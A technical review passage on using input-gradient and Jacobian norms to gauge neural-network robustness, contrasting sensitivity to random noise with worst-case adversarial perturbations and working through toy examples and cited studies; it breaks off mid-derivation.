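# Derivative size as a measure of neural network robustness, and where it misleads

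## What the derivative measures and what robustness means

A neural network classifier is robust if small changes to its input don't change its answer. Accurate classifiers often aren't robust. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested several image classifiers. For every picture they tried, they found a change too slight for a person to notice that made the network misclassify it. One network labelled a set of photographs correctly but labelled every altered copy "ostrich".

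Checking robustness directly is hard because an image contains many thousands of numbers, and nobody can try every small change to them. A common shortcut is to measure the network's derivative with respect to its input. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, so a small derivative suggests that a small change to the input will barely change the output. That inference depends on several conditions.

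### From input to prediction

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the function is a chain of simple layers, and the raw scores it outputs are called logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

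A toy classifier with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and three classes is enough to show all of this:

- cat logit = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1
- dog logit = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5
- horse logit = x₂ − 1.5

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the logits are 2, 1 and −1, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the prediction is "cat". Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.349.

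The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, so two classes tie and the prediction is about to change. Between cat and dog, the boundary is the line 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 = 0.

### Gradients and the Jacobian

The input gradient of an output is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. For the cat logit it is (3, −1), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03. The Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the outputs. The toy classifier is linear, so its logits have the same Jacobian at every input, but a real network's Jacobian changes from input to input.

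Researchers use "the gradient" of a classifier to mean derivatives of different quantities. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) differentiate the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) differentiate all the logits together in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) differentiate the probabilities in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, after finding that derivatives of the logits predicted test performance less well. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) differentiate the predicted class's logit minus another class's logit in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. This difference is the margin when the other class has the second-highest logit.

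The choice matters a lot, so here are all four for the toy classifier at (0.5, 0.5). The size of a vector is its ordinary length, and the size of a matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Derivative of | Entries | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the loss (cat correct) | (−1.14, 0.85) | 1.42 |
| the three logits | (3, −1), (−1, 2), (0, 1) | 4.00 |
| the three probabilities | (0.81, −0.60), (−0.74, 0.56), (−0.07, 0.04) | 1.37 |
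| the margin | (4, −3) | 5.00 |

One network at one input yields anything from 1.37 to 5, so a gradient norm means little until its author names the output.

### Small perturbations

A perturbation is a vector δ added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation (−0.08, 0.06) has size 0.1 in ℓ2 and 0.08 in ℓ∞. The inputs within distance ε of a given input form a ball around it. If the input has two pixels, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

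The same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.007 gives a perturbation of size 0.007 in ℓ∞ but about 2.7 in ℓ2. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the case for ℓ∞ from the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to a perturbation that stays below that precision in every pixel.

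The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Random noise is a perturbation drawn without regard to the network, usually from a Gaussian distribution, independently for each coordinate. A worst-case perturbation is the one within the size limit that does the most damage. In the toy classifier with an ℓ2 limit of 0.2, it is (−0.16, 0.12), a step directly against the gradient of the margin. It lowers the cat logit to 1.4 and raises the dog logit to 1.4, which puts the input exactly on the decision boundary. Half of random perturbations of the same length would raise the margin, and most of the others would lower it by less.

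With an ℓ∞ limit, the most damaging step moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, each in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by the limit times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, here 4 + 3 = 7, so a limit of 1/7, about 0.143, is enough to reach the boundary. This sum is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞. In general, the largest first-order change under a limit on the perturbation's norm is that limit times the dual norm of the gradient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

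An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". An attack is a procedure that searches for such perturbations. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use the word "attack" as shorthand in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, but point out that nothing in the mathematics requires intent.

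### Robustness at an input and over a test set

Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at an input *x* if it makes the same prediction at every point within distance ε of *x*. The toy classifier is robust at (0.5, 0.5) for any ε below 0.2 in ℓ2 or 0.143 in ℓ∞. The score for horse is too low to affect these limits. Such limits are harder to find for a real network, but some methods can prove a distance within which the prediction cannot change, called a certified radius.

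The definition concerns only stability, so a classifier can be robust at an input and still wrong, as the toy classifier would be if the picture at (0.5, 0.5) were really of a dog. The usual summary figure is therefore the robust accuracy at ε, which is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier gets right and at which it is ε-robust. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy.

In practice, researchers estimate this figure by running an attack on each test input and counting how many the network still classifies correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popularity of the term to Madry and colleagues, who used projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves it. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the estimate is either correct or too high. It can be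 far too high when a model has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are uninformative although its decision boundary is no further from the data. A robust accuracy therefore depends on the norm, the limit and the attack used to measure it.

### Lipschitz constants

The gradient describes a function at a point, while robustness concerns a whole ball of inputs around that point. Lipschitz constants connect the two. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. The global constant covers all inputs, and a local constant covers only those in a region, such as a ball.

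The function x³ sin(x), which Novak and colleagues mention, shows how much the local and global constants can differ. Between −0.01 and 0.01 it is almost flat, with a local constant of about 0.000004. Further out, its slope grows without limit, so it has no finite global constant.

For a differentiable function, the local Lipschitz constant on a ball equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states this result for ℓ2. Weng and colleagues give the general form, in which the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. A ball is convex, so the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The function's change along that segment is its average slope times the segment's length, and the average slope cannot exceed the steepest slope.

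Many networks are not differentiable everywhere because their layers use the ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and so has a kink at zero. The result still holds with a small change. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the Jacobian at a kink with the limits of Jacobians at differentiable points approaching it, together with weighted averages of those limits, and takes the largest norm among them.

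Lipschitz constants also explain part of the spread in the table above. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has a global Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so applying it to the logits at least halves the size of the Jacobian, here from 4.00 to 1.37.

### Why people use the derivative

The main attraction of the derivative is that it takes little computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, works backwards through the layers from the output. If it continues as far as the input, a single pass yields the whole input gradient of one output, however many pixels there are. The full Jacobian takes one pass for each class, or 1,000 passes for the standard ImageNet collection of photographs. Hoffman and colleagues avoid most of these passes by differentiating random combinations of the logits, which gives a good estimate of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm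 from as few as one pass.

Strong attacks need many passes through the network per input. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, timed several methods on one H100, a data-centre chip. AutoAttack, a standard battery of complementary attacks, took 5.4 hours to test one classifier on 1,000 inputs, or about 19 seconds per input. A score computed from margins and gradients took 27 seconds to cover 14 classifiers with ten images each, or about 0.2 seconds per image per classifier. The two timings used different models, so the hundredfold gap is only a rough guide. The score saves no time over weak attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, needs one gradient per input, as the score does, and took 19.4 seconds on the same 14 classifiers.

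Weng and colleagues objected for a different reason to judging a network by how well it withstands a particular attack. The result depends on the attack's strength as well as the network's robustness, and someone may later find a stronger attack. A derivative, by contrast, is a property of the network alone. It is also practical, because a Jacobian of the logits or probabilities requires no labels and a training procedure can penalize the derivative's size.

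### The argument and its premises

To first order, a perturbation δ changes an output by the dot product of the gradient and δ. If the norm of δ is at most ε, the largest possible change is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. So if the gradient is small, the output barely moves and the prediction stays the same. Conversely, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reason that adversarial examples suggest large gradients, because a small change in input produces a large change in output.

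Getting from "the derivatives we measured are small" to "this network is robust" takes five premises.

1. Linearity: the network is close enough to linear over the whole ball that the gradient at its centre gives the change anywhere inside it.
2. Margin: the resulting change is small compared with the margin at that input.
3. Norm: the norm applied to the gradient fits the kind of perturbation at issue.
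4. Coverage: the inputs at which someone measured the derivative represent the inputs that matter.
5. Label: the right answer is the same throughout the ball.

The first three premises together give ε-robustness at a single input. In the toy classifier, linearity holds exactly. The margin starts at 1 and its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 5, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1 can reduce the margin by at most 0.5, which leaves the prediction unchanged. For a real network, linearity is an approximation, which Hoffman and colleagues adopt "for sufficiently small perturbations". How small they must be depends on the network. The appropriate norm is different for random noise. Novak and colleagues show that the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian gives the typical size of the output change under very small Gaussian perturbations, which is an average rather than a maximum.

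Extending a conclusion about single inputs to the whole network depends on coverage, which is how well the tested inputs represent those the network will receive. Most studies average the derivative over a test set and use that average to represent every input, including unusual ones.

The label premise, that a small change to the input leaves the correct label unchanged, is about the task, so no measurement on the network can establish it. Szegedy and colleagues assumed it for images, reasoning that an imperceptible change does not normally turn one object into another. Novak and colleagues limited their claims to image classification and named weather forecasting as a task where a preference for insensitive functions may not be justified.

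## Why a small derivative implies insensitivity to small random noise

The argument that small derivatives make a network robust works best for small Gaussian noise, where a few lines of algebra prove the link to the Jacobian's Frobenius norm.

### The expected change under Gaussian noise

Let δ be noise whose coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance s², and let J be the Jacobian of the network f at the input x. Novak and colleagues give the following derivation for class probabilities, but it holds for any differentiable outputs.

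1. Replace the network with its linear approximation at x, so that f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ. The change in output k is then the sum of Jₖᵢδᵢ over all input coordinates i.
2. Square that sum. This gives a term JₖᵢJₖⱼδᵢδⱼ for every pair of coordinates i and j.
3. Average over the noise. Different coordinates are independent and have mean zero, so δᵢδⱼ averages to zero unless i = j, when it averages to s². Only the terms s²Jₖᵢ² survive.
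4. Add these up over all coordinates and outputs. The result is s² times the sum of the squared entries of J, which is the squared Frobenius norm:

average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ s²‖J‖²

The three logits of the toy classifier have a Jacobian of size 4, so noise with s = 0.05 changes them by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 in root mean square. The margin has a gradient of size 5, so by the same formula the noise changes it by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 in root mean square. The margin starts at 1, so about one draw in 30,000 moves the input across the boundary between cat and dog.

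Step 1 is the only approximation. For a single output with gradient g, the terms it drops involve the Hessian H, which is the matrix of second derivatives, and derivatives of higher order. The terms in s³ vanish because odd powers of a zero-mean Gaussian average to zero, a cancellation that *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also uses. The first correction that survives is

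s⁴ × (½‖H‖² + ¼(tr H)² + g·∇(tr H))

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H and ∇(tr H) is the gradient of that sum. The main term shrinks with s² and the correction with s⁴, so halving the noise cuts the relative error to about a quarter.

How small the noise has to be therefore depends on how fast the gradient changes. The function sin(10x) is a convenient example because its exact averages are easy to compute. The table gives the root-mean-square change at the function's steepest point and at its peak.

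| Point | Derivative | Predicted, s = 0.01 | Actual, s = 0.01 | Predicted, s = 0.1 | Actual, s = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| steepest (x = 0) | 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| peak (x = π/20) | 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.60 |

At the lower noise level, the derivative correctly identifies the sensitive point. At the higher level, the two points are almost equally sensitive, even though their derivatives are 10 and 0.

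A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, so all of the formula's error comes from noise draws that move the input out of the region containing x.

### An average over directions

The result concerns an average over random draws of small noise at one input. For a single output, the first-order change is Gaussian with standard deviation s‖g‖, so its size exceeds three times that value in 0.3% of draws. For several outputs together, Markov's inequality gives a looser bound, which is that the output moves by more than r with probability at most s²‖J‖²/r².

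The average is also over directions. A Jacobian stretches some input directions more than others, and its squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of input coordinates is the mean squared stretch over all directions. This mean can be small even if changes in a few directions have a large effect.

Measures of noise sensitivity also differ in how they combine the outputs. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) uses the same first-order expansion but averages the output changes before squaring, so a rise in one logit can cancel a fall in another. For the toy classifier, this measure gives 0.89s², compared with 16s² for the sum of squares.

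### Training with noise as a penalty on derivatives

By the early 1990s, researchers knew that adding noise to a network's training inputs could improve its accuracy on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that when the noise is small, this is equivalent to penalizing the network's squared first derivatives.

Bishop starts from the squared error, which is half the squared difference between the output y and the target t, averaged over the data. He adds noise of variance s² to each input coordinate, expands the output to second order and averages over the noise. For a single output, the error rises by

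½s² × average of [‖g‖² + (y − t) tr H]

The first term is the one derived above. The second is the residual, y − t, multiplied by the second-order change in the output. The earlier derivation did not include the second term because it compared the noisy output with the clean output, which leaves no residual. Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second term, which doesn't affect his conclusion.

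This second term is also proportional to s², so small noise alone does not justify dropping it. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) truncate the output at first order before squaring, so the term never appears. Bishop credits the full formula to Webb and notes that an earlier analysis by Matsuoka treated the second-order terms incorrectly.

The second term can be negative. Suppose the output overshoots its target by 0.2 at the top of a sharp bump, where g = 0 and tr H = −50. The bracket is then −10, so the noise lowers the error. It moves the input away from the peak, which brings the output down toward the target. Bishop points out that the formula has no lower bound, so it is unsuitable as a training objective.

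He removes the second term by considering only the minimum of the error. Without noise, the function that minimizes squared error returns the average target at each input. Small noise shifts this function by an amount proportional to s², so the average residual at each input is of order s². The term already has a factor of s², which makes its contribution of order s⁴. Individual residuals can remain large. For example, if half the examples at some input have target 0 and half have target 1, the best output is 0.5, and the residuals of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel because they multiply the same tr H.

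The remaining term is a penalty of ½s² times the average squared gradient. The equivalence requires a network flexible enough to represent the average target, training that reaches the minimum, and noise small enough for the s⁴ terms not to matter. If each input occurs only once in the training set, its average target is its label, so the network has to fit its training labels. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, described the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularization, which fairly describes training that has not reached the minimum.

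Bishop obtains a similar result for the cross-entropy loss with sigmoid outputs, except that the squared gradient of each probability y is divided by y(1 − y). In terms of the logit, the penalty is y(1 − y) times the logit's squared gradient. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, so training with noise does little to reduce the logit's gradient where the network is already confident.

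For one simple kind of network, the effect of noise has an exact formula. In 1992, Reed, Marks and Oh's *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* studied networks with a linear output and one hidden layer of S-shaped units, using the cumulative Gaussian as the S-shape. Averaging such a network's output over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation s is the same as dividing each hidden unit's weights and threshold by √(1 + s²‖w‖²), where w is the unit's weight vector. If ‖w‖ is 10, noise of s = 0.01 reduces the weights by 0.5% and noise of s = 0.1 reduces them by 29%. The noise is small only when s is well below 1/‖w‖, which is roughly the width of the unit's transition from low to high.

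### Early experiments with derivative penalties

Bishop's result suggests penalizing the derivatives directly instead of adding noise. Drucker and Le Cun had already added a function of the Jacobian to the training error in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). Rifai, Glorot and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011), using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and USPS, a smaller one.

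| Training method | Test error, MNIST | Test error, USPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no penalty | 1.82% | 5.74% |
| input noise | 1.33% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 4.85% |
| both | 1.19% | 4.60% |

Noise and the Jacobian penalty gave almost the same error, as the theory predicts, although networks with equal error rates can still compute different functions. Combining the two reduced the error further, which suggests that they are not fully interchangeable. The best noise level was s = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which may be large enough for second derivatives to matter. According to the same report, a Jacobian penalty guarantees flatness only for an infinitesimal step away from a training example.

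An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into an internal code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) trained one with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the code's Jacobian. On MNIST, its average Jacobian norm was 0.00007, compared with 0.00175 for an ordinary autoencoder. A classifier built on its code had a test error of 1.14%, compared with 1.78% for one built on the ordinary autoencoder's code.

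They then moved inputs in random directions by increasing distances and measured how far the code moved per unit of distance. For the autoencoder trained with the penalty, this ratio at first rose with distance, so the derivative at the starting point understated the effect of larger random changes. The ratio fell for most of the other autoencoders. Saturation partly explains the small derivatives, since on average 86% of the penalized network's hidden units were nearly fully on or fully off.

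### Jacobian norms in thousands of trained networks

Novak and colleagues ran the largest study of the Frobenius norm in this line of work. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings, ranging from 1 to 65,536 units in width and from 2 to 65 layers in depth. The main analysis kept only networks that fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

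One experiment tested whether a network is equally sensitive throughout its input space by training a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measuring its Jacobian norm along ellipses through that space. On randomly placed ellipses, which pass far from any real digit, the norm stayed roughly constant. On ellipses through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose in between, and it rose more when the three images showed different digits. A Jacobian norm measured on real images is therefore weak evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

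The main experiment compared the norm with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. On every data set tested, networks with smaller average norms on test images tended to have smaller gaps. The same pattern appeared when two networks differed in only one setting. Both the gap and the norm were smaller with correct labels than with random labels, with ReLU units than with a saturating unit, and with training on small batches than on all the data at once. Data augmentation, in this case training on shifted and flipped copies of the images, also reduced both.

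This is evidence about accuracy on new, clean images. The experiment did not add noise to test images and count errors, so the link between the Jacobian norm and noise still depends on the derivation. Novak and colleagues call what they measure "average-case sensitivity" and contrast it with work on adversarial examples, which concerns highly specific perturbations.

Their finding that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicts test performance better than the Jacobian of the logits also needs careful interpretation. They explain it with an approximation in which the logits' gradients have about the same size at every input. The gradient of the correct class's probability p is then proportional to p(1 − p). This factor, which is also the weight in Bishop's cross-entropy penalty, is small even when the network is confidently wrong, at about 0.001 when p = 0.001. Under that approximation, the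 norm differs between inputs only because the network's confidence differs, not because the logits are more sensitive to noise at some inputs than at others.

The same factor explains why the individual images with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, while some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. A confident wrong answer can have a tiny derivative, in which case small noise usually won't correct it.

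### Measuring the effect of noise directly

One can also measure a network's response to random noise directly, by adding noise to its inputs. Levene and Harris (2026) do this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treating the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to the test inputs, scaled to the spread of each numeric feature, and compute the network's mean squared error. They repeat this many times to estimate the 95th percentile of the error. They then divide this by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the noise level σ, which runs from 0 to 1. For classifiers, the error compares the predicted probabilities with the correct class.

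They fit an S-shaped curve to each plot and mark its knee, the point where it bends most sharply before the steep part. The table gives their results for noise added to every numeric feature.

| Data set | σ at which error doubles | σ at the knee | Error at the knee, relative to no noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.408 | 17.6 |
| flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.260 | 6.8 |
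| heart disease | above 1 | 0.161 | 1.2 |
| breast cancer | 0.303 | 0 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | 0.153 | 0.187 | 2.8 |

Levene and Harris interpret the flat start of the curve as a region where the network is locally linear. This fits the theory, because a well-trained network's extra error should at first grow in proportion to σ². But they did not compute any derivatives, so their interpretation is untested. The fitted curves are also least reliable for small noise, where the theory applies. The breast cancer curve starts at 0.9, although the ratio without noise is 1 by definition.

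Their ranking of the data sets is harder to accept. It places cancer deaths first and MNIST last because it rescales every curve to the same height and compares only the shapes. Cancer deaths come last if the data sets are ranked by the noise level at which the error doubles. Measuring error relative to the error without noise also makes accurate networks look fragile. MNIST starts from an error of 0.014 and heart disease from 0.106, so the digit classifier with its error doubled is still far more accurate than the heart disease classifier without noise. The two regression data sets have only 31 examples each, and the networks were tested on their training examples.

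The direct method remains valid for large noise, where the Jacobian's linear approximation fails. But each result applies to a single noise level, while one Jacobian norm covers every level small enough for the approximation to hold. Sampling error is a minor problem, since 200 draws estimate the mean squared change to within about 10% for a single output and small noise.

*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses both methods on world models, networks that predict how a scene will change in response to actions. It compares models trained with and without Gaussian noise on four simulated control tasks. On every task, the model trained with noise had a lower squared Frobenius norm, whether estimated from small changes to the input or from the Jacobian. According to the paper, the analysis applies only near the inputs evaluated and gives no global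 guarantee of robustness.

The same study tested the models on blurred images. On one task, Cube, training with noise had cut the divergence between predictions from clean and noisy images to about 4% of its former value, but under blur the divergence was 22% to 58% larger than without it. On another task, Reacher, noise training reduced the divergence under blur by more than 80%. Blur shifts an image in a direction that depends on its content, and the average effect over all directions does not determine the effect of any one direction. The blur may also have been too large for a linear approximation.

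## Why insensitivity to random noise does not protect against worst-case perturbations

A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a perturbation chosen to change its output. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian measures the average effect of small random noise. Measuring the effect of a worst-case perturbation requires a different norm, and for a large image that effect can be hundreds of times that of random noise of the same size.

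### The largest first-order change

To first order, a perturbation δ changes an output by g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all input coordinates, where g is the output's gradient with respect to the input. The largest such change is therefore the limit on the norm of δ times the dual norm of g.

- Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, so the sum is at most ε‖g‖₁.
- Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ε‖g‖₂, with equality when δ points along g.
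- If the absolute changes may not add up to more than ε (an ℓ1 limit), the best choice spends the whole allowance on the coordinate with the largest derivative. The change is then ε times that derivative's absolute value, which is ε‖g‖∞.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that, to first order, a perturbation δ with ℓp norm at most ε can change the loss by up to ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and 1/p + 1/q = 1. They point out that the dual norm ‖g‖_q appears only because the perturbation can adapt to the gradient. A perturbation chosen this way gives every term gᵢδᵢ the same sign, whereas random noise gives the terms random signs, so they mostly cancel when summed.

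### Ten thousand small weights

If a linear output has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate changes the output by about 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A worst-case perturbation of 0.01 per coordinate changes the output by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Both perturbations have a length of about 1, so neither their size per coordinate nor their total length distinguishes them.

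When random and worst-case perturbations have the same size per coordinate, the worst-case effect is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times the typical random effect, where g is the margin's gradient. This ratio ranges from 1, when only one coordinate has a nonzero derivative, to √d, when all d coordinates have derivatives of equal size. In the two-pixel toy classifier, g = (4, −3), so the ratio is only 7/5 = 1.4. When the perturbations instead have the same Euclidean length, the ratio of the effects is about √d for any gradient, because a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along g.

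A small ℓ2 gradient norm limits the worst case because, to first order, a perturbation of length ε can change the output by at most ε‖g‖₂. But inferring that norm from the effect of random noise gives too small a value unless we correct for dimension. In the example, the steepest slope is 1, but noise of length 1 moves the output by only 0.01, which might suggest a slope of 0.01.

### Growth with the number of inputs

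The weights in this example are realistic. Before training, engineers usually give a neuron random weights with variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps its output about the same size however many inputs it has. With d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. The ℓ2 norm of the weights stays near 1 as d grows, while the ℓ1 norm grows as d × 1/√d = √d.

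The table applies this to a neuron whose weights all have size 1/√d.

| Input | Coordinates | Change from noise of 0.01 | Largest change at 0.01 per coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 × 28 grey image | 784 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.01 | 3.88 |

A noise test gives the same result at every resolution, even though the worst case is 14 times larger in the last row than in the first.

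Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that whole networks behave in the same way at initialisation. Their theorem covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with He initialisation, a standard scheme of the kind just described, and assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient then grows as √d, regardless of the number and arrangement of the layers. The derivative with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output, and the scaling of the weights exactly offsets the number of paths.

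The worst-case effect also grows as √d under an ℓ2 limit, because a fixed change per pixel has an ℓ2 length proportional to √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d because they held the size of the weights fixed. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose layers have shortcuts around them. It describes untrained networks, but the same growth appeared after training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

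### Proofs for random networks

A large change in the output matters only if it changes the prediction. For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that it usually does. Most earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, and the first for convolutional networks allowed larger perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that smaller ones are enough.

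They study a classifier with one output, whose sign gives the class, and an input with no coordinate larger than 1 in absolute value. In outline, their proof shows that three things hold with high probability:

1. The output at the input is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

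Suppose the output is positive. A path of length 2a/C that follows the gradient downhill has a slope of at least 2C/3 throughout, so the output falls by at least 4a/3. This takes it below zero and changes the class. The full proof shows that a single step along the gradient at the input is also enough.

None of these constants depends on d, the number of input coordinates, while the length of a typical input grows as √d. The perturbation needed therefore shrinks relative to the input as 1/√d. Even a linear classifier with random weights requires a perturbation of about that size, so the result is essentially the best possible. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast the layers widen, and smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

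These results concern a fixed input. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) bounds the global Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope over all inputs. For a random ReLU network with one hidden layer and the usual He initialisation, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant lies, with high probability, between two positive numbers that do not depend on the input dimension or the width. For deeper networks, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the width and exponentially with the depth.

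Random networks can therefore be vulnerable without being steep in ℓ2. A linear neuron with a weight vector of length 1 shows why. An input of length √d aligned with the weights would produce an output of √d, but a typical input is nearly perpendicular to them and produces an output of about 1. A step of length about 1 along the weights is then enough to cancel the output. However, these networks are untrained, so the proofs apply only to the start of training.

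### How far noise must travel to reach the boundary

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compared the shortest distance, r, from an image to the decision boundary of trained networks with the distance to the boundary along a randomly chosen line through the image.

Suppose an image is at distance r from a flat decision boundary, and let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Moving the image one unit in a random direction v brings it only |v·n| closer to the boundary, so a perturbation in that direction must have length r/|v·n| to reach it. In d dimensions, |v·n| is typically about 1/√d, so the required length is typically about √d times r. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

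They also studied attackers who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The part of n that lies in the subspace has a length of about √(m/d), so the attacker needs a perturbation of about r√(d/m). Restricting the attacker to a random subspace gives little protection, since an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest one. With ten random directions to combine, the factor for the 224 by 224 image falls from 388 to 123.

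These laws can fail when the boundary is curved. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius R of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, from either side, at its most sharply bent point. Their theorem requires R to be at least about 5rd/m when m is large, because the path to the boundary, of length r√(d/m), runs almost parallel to it. Over that length, a boundary of radius R bends away from a flat one by about r²d/(2mR), which has to be small compared with r.

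The condition is strictest for a single random direction, where m = 1. For the 224 by 224 image, R would then have to be more than 750,000 times r.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the subspace law on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger VGG networks trained on ImageNet. They divided the length of the required subspace perturbation by the length of the shortest perturbation they could find, then divided this ratio by √(d/m). The average over 1,000 images was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and every subspace size, from a quarter of the dimensions down to a hundredth.

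This strongly supports the law in subspaces of that size. The measurements did not include single random directions, for which the evidence is mainly pictures of two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these pictures look nearly flat except where the regions of different classes meet, though the MNIST boundary is visibly more curved than the others.

Another demonstration used perturbations built only from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. A faint combination of these changed a network's label for a flowerpot picture from "potflower" to "pineapple", although the picture looked the same as before. The subspace spanned by these copies was not random, but the result suggests that an attacker can fool a network even under severe restrictions.

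### What an error rate under noise implies

The same geometry works in reverse, giving an estimate of the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat boundary at distance r from a correctly classified image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation s in any number of dimensions. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, then

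r = −sΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

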